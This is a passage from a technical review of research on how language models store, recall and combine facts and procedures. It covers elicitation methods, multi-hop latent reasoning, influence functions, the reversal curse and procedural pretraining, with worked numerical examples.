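| In one of many samples | Enough guesses will include the answer | Use questions with many possible answers |
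| After written reasoning | The model works out the answer from other facts | Replace the reasoning with meaningless text |
| After an internal intervention | The inserted activation carries the answer | Insert an activation from a problem with a different answer |

The risk that repeated sampling finds the right answer by chance depends on how many answers are plausible. If a model guesses at random among 20 years, 100 samples will include the right one 99.4% of the time, compared with 1% if it guesses among 10,000 names.

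Worked examples carry a further risk, because a model can learn the procedure from them. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, a single program was enough to teach an invented algorithm. Success after examples is therefore better evidence that the model already knew a fact the examples don't mention than that it already knew the procedure they demonstrate.

An internal intervention can supply the whole answer. Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, asked SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, questions that required moving forward from a weekday twice. The model answered 32% of one set correctly. Copying in its late-layer state from a one-step question with the same answer raised this to 94–96%. Serval used this result to check that the method could write an answer into the model. It is not evidence that the model could take both steps. The same objection applies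 to the activation transplants between Python code and bare symbols. It applies less to Yang and colleagues' work, which amplified task heads using averages from many different inputs.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on them, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5. Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model marked the answers. The score for question q was

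g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original text, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as encoded if g(q) was above 0.5 for either task. To test recall, they asked for the object of the fact and for its subject, each in two wordings, without giving the text. The fact counted as known only if g(q) was above 0.5 for all four questions.

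Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while the share it had encoded but did not recall grew.

The definitions create part of this gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question about a fact, with or without the source text, and its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of facts, but all four questions for only 66%. This would look like a failure of recall even though the source text had no effect. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another, so the definitions should create a smaller gap than this. The source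 text might also help the model infer an answer it had not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

Comparisons that use the same number of questions avoid the first problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when it reversed that order. A model might name the club that hosted Oasis's first concert but fail to name the band that played its first concert there. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that the models know the association in both directions. But if the options include Oasis, the model can start from the band and use the fact in its original direction, which may explain its success.

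Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of those facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited.

Rewording made much less difference. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with more natural versions and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. These tests compare overall performance, so they could miss cases where a model recalls some facts only with one wording and other facts only with the other. The rewording was also milder than replacing digits with number words. Still, a change of direction seems to affect factual recall in these models more than an ordinary paraphrase.

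### What written reasoning adds

In the models trained to reason, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, but at most 20% of those that were not encoded. This difference fits improved recall better than mostly lucky guesses, which should have helped similarly with both groups. However, a model that has encoded a fact may also have learned more related facts from which to infer it.

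In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 2,000 questions, most of which needed only one fact, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. They estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset, and often helped more when k was large. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on one of the two datasets, it nearly doubled the score. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the advantage would shrink as the number of samples grew, because the model would find those answers without reasoning too. For one dataset, the researchers chose relations with many possible answers to limit lucky guesses.

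They then replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this text, accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one dataset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length mattered. On the first dataset, the benefit grew until the text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can store facts it fails to reach, because the repeated sentence contains no information about the answer.

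The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the list back to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. However, a model can infer the answer from some lists. In one example, the question was about the tenth king of Nepal, and the model listed the kings in order in its reasoning. With the first nine names, a model can continue a familiar sequence instead of recalling the tenth king directly.

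Reasoning can also lead a model away from a fact it knows. On the first dataset, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A wrong answer after written reasoning therefore does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

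Training can improve this kind of recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.1% on TriviaQA with its usual reasoning and 45.2% when they made it answer without reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score slightly, to 61.2%. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, perhaps because the model had already learned to reason well there.

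They next trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers to TriviaQA questions without judging the reasoning. The table shows its scores on questions from the test sets:

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

All the gains except the one on SimpleQA were statistically significant. The model might have learned some of the facts it needed from training on trivia, but this is less likely to explain the gains on other datasets. On a stricter measure that required the exact answer phrase, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%. Much of that rise probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

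Ma and Hewitt found that on many questions the model newly solved after training, it stated the right answer sooner. They did not find that its reasoning had improved consistently. The model may have become better at guessing what a trivia answer looks like, so the training results are weaker evidence of facts it had stored but not reached than the results with meaningless text.

### When the first answer comes too late

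A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here Lennon, the bridge entity.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They separated the questions a model answered correctly from those it failed despite answering each part correctly on its own. They also excluded questions the model could still answer when a part such as "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed, since a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues note that a model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United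 States" because her name and that country often appear together.

To find where the bridge entity appeared, Biran and colleagues copied the vector at the end of "Imagine" into a separate prompt that made the model describe what it represented. The model named the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, usually when the vector came from an early layer. The final answer typically appeared in later layers, at the last token.

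This order may explain the failures. If the early layers store much of the model's information about Lennon, they cannot retrieve it when "Lennon" becomes available only after they have run. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions and at layer 8.9 in successful ones. It also appeared later in failed questions in three other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two.

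Back-patching tests the explanation as follows:

1. Run the question and save the vector at one token in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, but insert the saved vector at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The vector came from the model's own failed run, so nothing from outside supplied the answer. But a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and a question counted as repaired if any one of them worked. If each pair had only a 0.2% chance of producing the answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, 63% of questions would count as repaired. The pairs are far from independent, but the test still needs a control for accidental successes.

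Serval added a control by also inserting vectors from questions with different answers. These tests used the weekday questions, not facts about people. In the first run, moving the vector from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 36.7% right answers, compared with 29.0% for the control. In the second run, that advantage shrank to 2.8 percentage points, and moving the vector from layer 19 to layer 10 had a larger one, with 40.0% against 31.2% for the control. In the third run, the move from layer 16 to 13 regained its advantage and the move from layer 19 to 10 lost its advantage. Serval concludes that effects this small do not reliably show where the second step happens.

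Models may not always work through a question's steps in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal on two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. If so, a model could fail because of weak recall or poor selection, even if no step came too late.

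Information can also be present at one token but reach another only in later layers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that patching an entity's name at its own token changed the answer 90–100% of the time in early and middle layers, while patching the final token in those layers had almost no effect. In late layers, the pattern reversed. The paper interprets this as late routing of knowledge that was already present.

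A third obstacle is that the model may represent the bridge entity in a form that the next lookup can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that in models trained on artificial facts, an entity produced as an answer did not work as the subject of another fact. Adding training sequences that just repeated each entity fixed this.

Written reasoning can get around all these obstacles. If the model writes "John Lennon", the name re-enters at the first layer as ordinary text. Meaningless text can't do this, because its words are the same whatever the model has worked out.

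Newer models do better even without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions this way, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. One two-step question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The failures of smaller models therefore do not reflect a fixed limit on what transformers can do in one pass.

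### Tests of values that the model never writes

Researchers may fail to find an intermediate value that a model did compute, as Merin (2026) shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. Merin wrote ten versions of a word problem that differed in a single digit, then looked for traces of that digit at the last token. An ordinary probe read it only 12–27% of the time in four models, where chance was 10%. After Merin subtracted the average activation for the ten versions, a probe read the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three of the models. The digit had been present, but differences between questions hid it from the ordinary probe.

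Merin then developed a test for whether a model has computed a value, and fixed the rules for most of the experiments before running them. The test compares problems that differ only in whether they add or subtract two numbers. If the model has calculated the result, its activations should track the sum more closely in addition problems and the difference more closely in subtraction problems.

The first version of the test compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference. As a positive control, Merin ran it just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate result, which the model got right 91% of the time. The test should have detected the value there, but it scored 0.017, below the threshold. Without this control, Merin might have concluded from the test that other values were missing.

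The probes had failed to single out the correct operation because the activations encoded the two numbers so fully that a probe could read almost any function of them, including random ones, with 99–100% accuracy.

The replacement test removes what simple copies of the numbers can explain, then measures how much of the remaining variation each result accounts for. Let S be the share for the sum and D the share for the difference:

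I = ½ [(S − D in additions) + (D − S in subtractions)]

If the sum explains 12% and the difference 4% in additions, while the sum explains 5% and the difference 11% in subtractions, then I = ½(8 + 6) = 7 percentage points. If the sum explained the activations better than the difference by 8 points in both kinds of problem, the two parts would cancel and I would be zero.

This version passed new positive controls in two models and gave no false positives on 420 simulated datasets. In small models trained from scratch, however, it detected a value at positions where the model did not use it.

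Merin tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses its internal representation of a country to answer a question. The prompts asked for the capital of the country containing a given city, so the model had to identify the country without writing it. At the city's token, replacing the part of the activation that represented the country with the part for another country changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onwards, but replacing even the whole activation did not change the answer through layer 20, so the model was not using the country at that token in those layers.

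### Partial rules

A model can have part of a procedure, whereas its recall of a fact is usually either right or wrong. For example, it might add number words correctly when there is nothing to carry but fail on "forty-eight plus twenty-seven". A few successes on easy sums would then be poor evidence that it had a general method but failed to use it on the harder ones.

The fairest comparison uses the same sums in both forms. Suppose a model solves 87 of 100 sums written in digits and 36 of the same sums written in words, close to the median accuracies de Varda and colleagues found. The model then solves at least 51 sums in digits that it gets wrong in words. A missing method of addition cannot explain those failures, because the model can add the same numbers in digits, but trouble reading the number words could.

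If the model instead fails on the same kind of problem in both forms, such as problems that require carrying, the rule itself is probably incomplete. Testing this also requires new inputs, because a model can remember particular problems. Merin tested Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, on 100 published school problems and on 500 versions with different names and numbers. It solved 18.0% of the originals and 9.2% of the new versions. The model may have remembered some of the originals, but the new numbers may also have been harder.

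A model can be able to do each step of a task and still fail to combine them. SmolLM3-3B correctly answered 96% of Serval's one-step weekday questions, so if two steps were independent and equally accurate, it would answer about 92% of two-step questions correctly. It answered 36%, compared with 14% for guessing. The model could shift a weekday, but something prevented it from using one result to calculate the next. Qwen3-0.6B correctly answered only 31% of one-step questions and 29% of two-step questions, so there is little reason to suspect that its two-step failures hide an ability it didn't use.

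A right answer also doesn't show that the model performed each step. In two-step sums that Qwen2.5-7B answered directly and correctly, Merin replaced all the activations between the equation for the intermediate result and the token just before the answer. The model then gave the answer expected from a different intermediate result in at most 0.3% of cases, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers. The model apparently did not carry the intermediate result forward as a separate value. It may have combined all three numbers near the end, or it may have learned the answers to particular combinations, in which case the method would not extend to larger numbers.

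### Consequences for capability tests

One failed wording is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose that a tester considers it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a task, and that a model with the ability would fail this wording 60% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

The failure has lowered the probability that the model has the knowledge only from 50% to 37.5%. If ten wordings failed independently, the probability would fall to 0.6%. But ten paraphrases that all write the numbers in words could all fail for that same reason, so the other nine might add little evidence to the first.

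A test meant to rule out an ability should therefore vary factors known to affect performance, such as notation, question format and the direction of a fact. It should also allow written reasoning, which can draw on what a model stores for other question formats, sample answers repeatedly, and estimate how often guessing would succeed. Even such a test does not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. With written reasoning, the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested still could not recall 11–12% of the facts, although they had encoded nearly all the facts in the test.

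Testers can also train the model briefly, but they then have to determine whether the training uncovered an ability or taught it. They could train on a few kinds of problem and test on others, then do the same with a comparable model that had never learned the skill. If both models improved equally, the training probably taught the skill, but if only the first improved, that model probably already had some of what it needed.

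## How training ties knowledge to the form in which it was learned

A model that solves sums in digits but fails on the same sums in words has probably seen far more sums in digits during training. Whether this explains the failure depends on what the model learns from each example. From a document containing "44 + 22 = 66", it might learn only that sum, or it might improve a method that also works for other sums and forms. Researchers have studied this by tracing a trained model's answers back to training documents and by training new models on controlled text.

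### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents that made two models more likely to give the answers they gave. The direct test would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the results, but this would cost far too much for millions of documents. An influence function instead estimates what would happen if one document counted slightly more in training:

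influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's prediction error on document x, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The gradient ∇L determines the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks that movement in directions where it would sharply raise the average training error, and ∇f measures how the answer's log-probability changes with the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight. If the document's gradient is −0.4, H is 2, and the log-probability rises by 3 per unit of weight, the influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. The positive score means that the document makes the answer more likely.

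Ruis and colleagues studied versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents from the training data and scored each against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. Both models wrote out their steps, and the scores covered both the steps and the final answer. The study therefore concerns written reasoning, unlike most research on arithmetic circuits.

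Documents that influenced the answer to one reasoning question tended to influence answers to others that required the same procedure with different numbers. This correlation was strongest for questions about slopes in the larger model. It was mostly absent between factual questions, which suggests that each fact depended on its own documents. It was also mostly absent for control questions that looked like reasoning problems but required no reasoning, so similar wording cannot explain the result. Some of the correlation did seem to come from how the steps were formatted.

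The researchers then looked for the answers themselves in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The researchers counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents. The sample did contain some of these answers. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500. The documents that ranked highly often explained the method. For all 20 slope questions in the larger model, and 16 of them in the smaller one, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope.

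Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, per unit of information in the answer. This fits with the model having learned a method from many sources. In the 35B model, however, the most influential documents accounted for a larger share of total influence on reasoning than on facts, which was less expected. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it.

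These findings are evidence against models storing the answer to each problem as a separate fact. They are consistent with a shared circuit, since a document about one slope helps with others, but also with a collection of narrow rules, since many documents could strengthen the same rule. They are also compatible with the finding that arithmetic relies on weights that most text rarely uses, because a method can be common in mathematical documents and rare elsewhere.

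The questions within a task differed more in their numbers than in their form. Scoring the same documents against "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two" would show whether training text written in digits helps the model answer both.

### How well influence scores predict interventions

The sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so models might retrieve their reasoning from rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the sample included answers to many of the steps, and these answers had little influence. Their scores also excluded fine-tuning and covered only the feed-forward weights, so they leave out anything the attention heads learned.

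An influence score is a prediction about retraining, and tests of these predictions have had mixed results. In a fine-tuning experiment by Ruis and colleagues, removing the most influential documents reduced a 7B model's accuracy more than removing random ones. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) tested induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing the most influential training samples (at most 10% of the total) delayed the formation of these heads, and repeating those samples sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength even when the influential samples were removed, so this general skill did not depend on any small set of documents.

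Tracing facts works less well. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They took the facts that only the full model had learned and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts. When they applied a method similar to that of Ruis and colleagues to a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one part and 19% mentioned both. A document can therefore rank highly because it makes "France" a more likely word, even if it doesn't state the fact.

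Scores for fine-tuning examples can also poorly predict the effect of removing them. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B and used scores to look for the examples behind behaviours such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples mostly reduced these behaviours no more than removing random ones did. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours, and that almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's responses would bring them out.

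Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the training examples selected by influence scores, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting random examples did. Influence scores can therefore find relevant examples without predicting the effect of removing them. One possible reason is that the examples are redundant. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, point out that the scores may miss cases where removing a single sentence has no effect but removing a whole group does.

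The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between facts and reasoning is therefore more reliable than the rank of any one document. Errors in the method could produce that contrast only if the method missed answers to sums more often than answers to factual questions. This could happen if models learn sums partly through their attention weights, which the scores don't include.

### Facts learned in one wording

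In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) provided early evidence that the wording of training text affects whether a model can use a fact. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

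When each person had only one biography, with the details always in the same order, the models memorised the text but answered almost none of the test questions. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data included several wordings of each biography, shuffled sentences, or full names in place of pronouns. Varying only some people's biographies also improved accuracy on questions about the others.

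Probes showed why varying the biographies helped. With variation, a person's details could be read almost linearly from the model's activations at their name. Without it, the details were spread across the words of the biography. In a fixed text, a model can predict someone's field of study from everything before it, including the birth date and university, but a question supplies the name without those earlier sentences. If feed-forward layers are viewed as an addressable memory, the model had learned a key that included the surrounding text, and the question did not match that key. Shuffling the sentences leaves the name as the only reliable clue.

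The timing of the questions also mattered. When the models were trained from the start on the biographies together with questions about half of the people, they correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Fine-tuning on the questions afterwards did not achieve this. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, by contrast, an activation from another prompt made facts available in a list format the model had not been trained on. Their training statements contained little except the subject and the relation, so the model may have had to attach each fact to its subject.

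*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyses fine-tuning mathematically in a simplified model. In this model, fine-tuning has to cover enough of the ways the original training expressed each relation, or stored facts can remain inaccessible. It does not have to revisit every stored fact.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a related pattern in eleven real models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They built new relations by relabelling the answers to existing ones. For example, if the label for every place in Europe is "crab", Paris and Munich both get that label. They fine-tuned a model on the labels for some places, without explaining the rule, and tested it on others. To do well, the model had to use what it had already learned about continents.

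Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92 in each model) with how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original answers, how common the subjects were in training text, and the number of subjects and answers. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support such learning "active" and facts that a model can recall but not build on "inert". They did not change how readable any fact was, so the result does not prove that readability causes success.

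Studies of both real and invented facts support the idea that models look up a fact by its subject. The results are also partly consistent with separate storage for each question format, because a model that can state a fact in one setting may be unable to use it in another.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is" with A. For example, after learning that a fictional person named Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey through Time*, the model fails to name her when asked who directed the film.

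*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse partly to next-token training. A sentence that names a director before a film directly trains the model to predict the film from the director, but not the director from the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including asymmetric weights, a bias in factual recall and entangled representations of concepts.

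Training a model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides can help it answer reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, showed models many facts in both directions, then tested them on facts they had seen in only one. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the reversed questions was close to zero. With hidden-word training, accuracy on fictional celebrities was 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, which practised restoring sentences with words hidden. When the training never hid the first entity (Daphne Barrington in the example), accuracy fell to 0%. The models therefore had to practise predicting that entity, and processing text in both directions was not enough.

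Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the feed-forward activations just before the answer for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive relationship between them. The researchers infer that the models store two entries rather than one that works in both directions. But the two questions have different answers, so the activations at that point could differ even if both answers came from a shared entry. Editing the fact in one direction and testing it in the other would be more informative.

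*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* instead keeps next-token training and changes only the training data. It reports that even a one-layer transformer can then learn to reverse facts, so next-token training does not make the curse inevitable.

Storing a fact in only one direction is consistent with an addressable memory, as is the failure of edits to carry over when the question is reversed. Having two entries for one fact, one for each direction, would also resemble having separate storage for each question format, although reversing a question is not the same as changing its format.

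### Components that can use a new fact

A model can sometimes draw conclusions from a new fact without any training on those conclusions. After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it may answer that people in his city speak Japanese. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, explain this ability with what they call extractive structures, which have three parts:

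- Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights.
- Upstream components process the question so that it retrieves the fact.
- Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into an answer, such as Tokyo into Japanese.

They taught OLMo-7B facts about invented people, then returned some layers to their old weights. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is best and random guessing would average 9.5:

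| Layers returned to their old weights | Language of the person's city | Person linked to a landmark's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two-thirds | 8.40 | 1.85 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 6.30 |

The question about language requires the model to use the new fact first and then look up something else, so the fact has to be in the earlier layers. The question about a landmark requires the new fact last, and later layers matter more.

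The researchers also froze the earlier layers before teaching the facts. The model learned just as well where each person lived, but the right language had an average rank of 6.50. It had stored the facts where the components needed for the next step could not use them. This helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in almost any layer without changing its consequences.

Feng and colleagues hypothesise that a model builds these structures when it encounters the consequences of facts it already knows. If so, the order of the training data should matter. They tested this with two invented relations, "dax" and "wug". Each person "daxes" a city and "wugs" that city's animal. They trained the model on both relations for 80 people, then taught it only which cities 20 new people dax.

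The model could work out the new people's animals if the original training had put the facts about cities first or mixed the two relations. It could not if all the facts about animals had come first, although it had learned the training examples equally well. When a model learns consequences before the facts they follow from, training does not push it to learn how to infer the consequences from the facts.

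Feng and colleagues then tried to transfer the structures without the facts. They calculated how the weights changed when a model that knew the cities learned the animals, and added that change to a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by those different cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the change from learning the animals alone improved the rank only to 8.38. The transfer also made the original animals more likely, so the weight change contained some memorised answers as well as a reusable method.

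The results combine two of the views, since particular weights store each fact, as in an addressable memory, while shared components process many facts. The results may also explain why OLMo models acquired facts in one question format before another. A model may store a fact before it has developed the components that a format requires.

But the order of training alone cannot explain the results of the biography experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned the facts before the questions, which should have helped, yet they failed to answer correctly unless the wording of the biographies had varied. Apparently, a fact must be stored where a model's other components can access it, and those components must have learned to use it.

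### Procedures learned from abstract data

Procedures may depend less on the wording of the training text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms before training them on ordinary text. The sequences contained no facts about the world and required the model to apply rules such as sorting symbols, removing duplicates or balancing brackets.

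This stage was equivalent to only 0.1–0.3% of the ordinary training data in the main comparisons, but it let models reach the same prediction error with 55% of the usual natural-language text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. Shuffling the symbols within the sequences removed the benefit in tests of basic skills, so the models had learned something from their structure.

To find which weights produced the benefit, the researchers kept either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights from the abstract stage and reset the rest to random values before continuing training. Keeping the attention weights worked best for code without comments, and keeping the feed-forward weights worked best for natural language. For text that mixed language with code or mathematics, keeping both generally worked best.

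The results for basic skills were less uniform. After abstract training on removing duplicates, a small model scored 18.9% on recalling an item from a list, compared with 11.3% for a model without that training. Keeping only the trained model's attention weights raised its score to 88.9%, so the feed-forward weights had apparently learned something that interfered with the task. But for addition with the digits reversed, keeping only the attention weights generally did not work best.

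Jiang and colleagues also combined attention weights from a model trained on removing duplicates with feed-forward weights from a model trained on a cellular automaton, a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of cells. Across four tasks, including two kinds of addition, average accuracy after further training was 89.3%, compared with 57.4% without any abstract training.

These results complicate the view that feed-forward layers store facts, since those layers helped with natural language after training on data that contained none. Attention helped with code, so it matters more that Ruis and colleagues left attention out of their influence scores. However, the experiments show only which weights give later training a useful start, and don't show where the finished model keeps its procedures. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests of separate components used smaller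 ones.

The abstract symbols had no counterparts in ordinary text, so the researchers reset the model's initial vectors for all tokens before training it on that text. Whatever carried over could not depend on the original notation. This supports the view that different forms can share a circuit, at least for basic operations such as copying or tracking order. It is weaker evidence that they can share one for addition, because a model that can track order in abstract sequences still has to learn what "forty-four" means.
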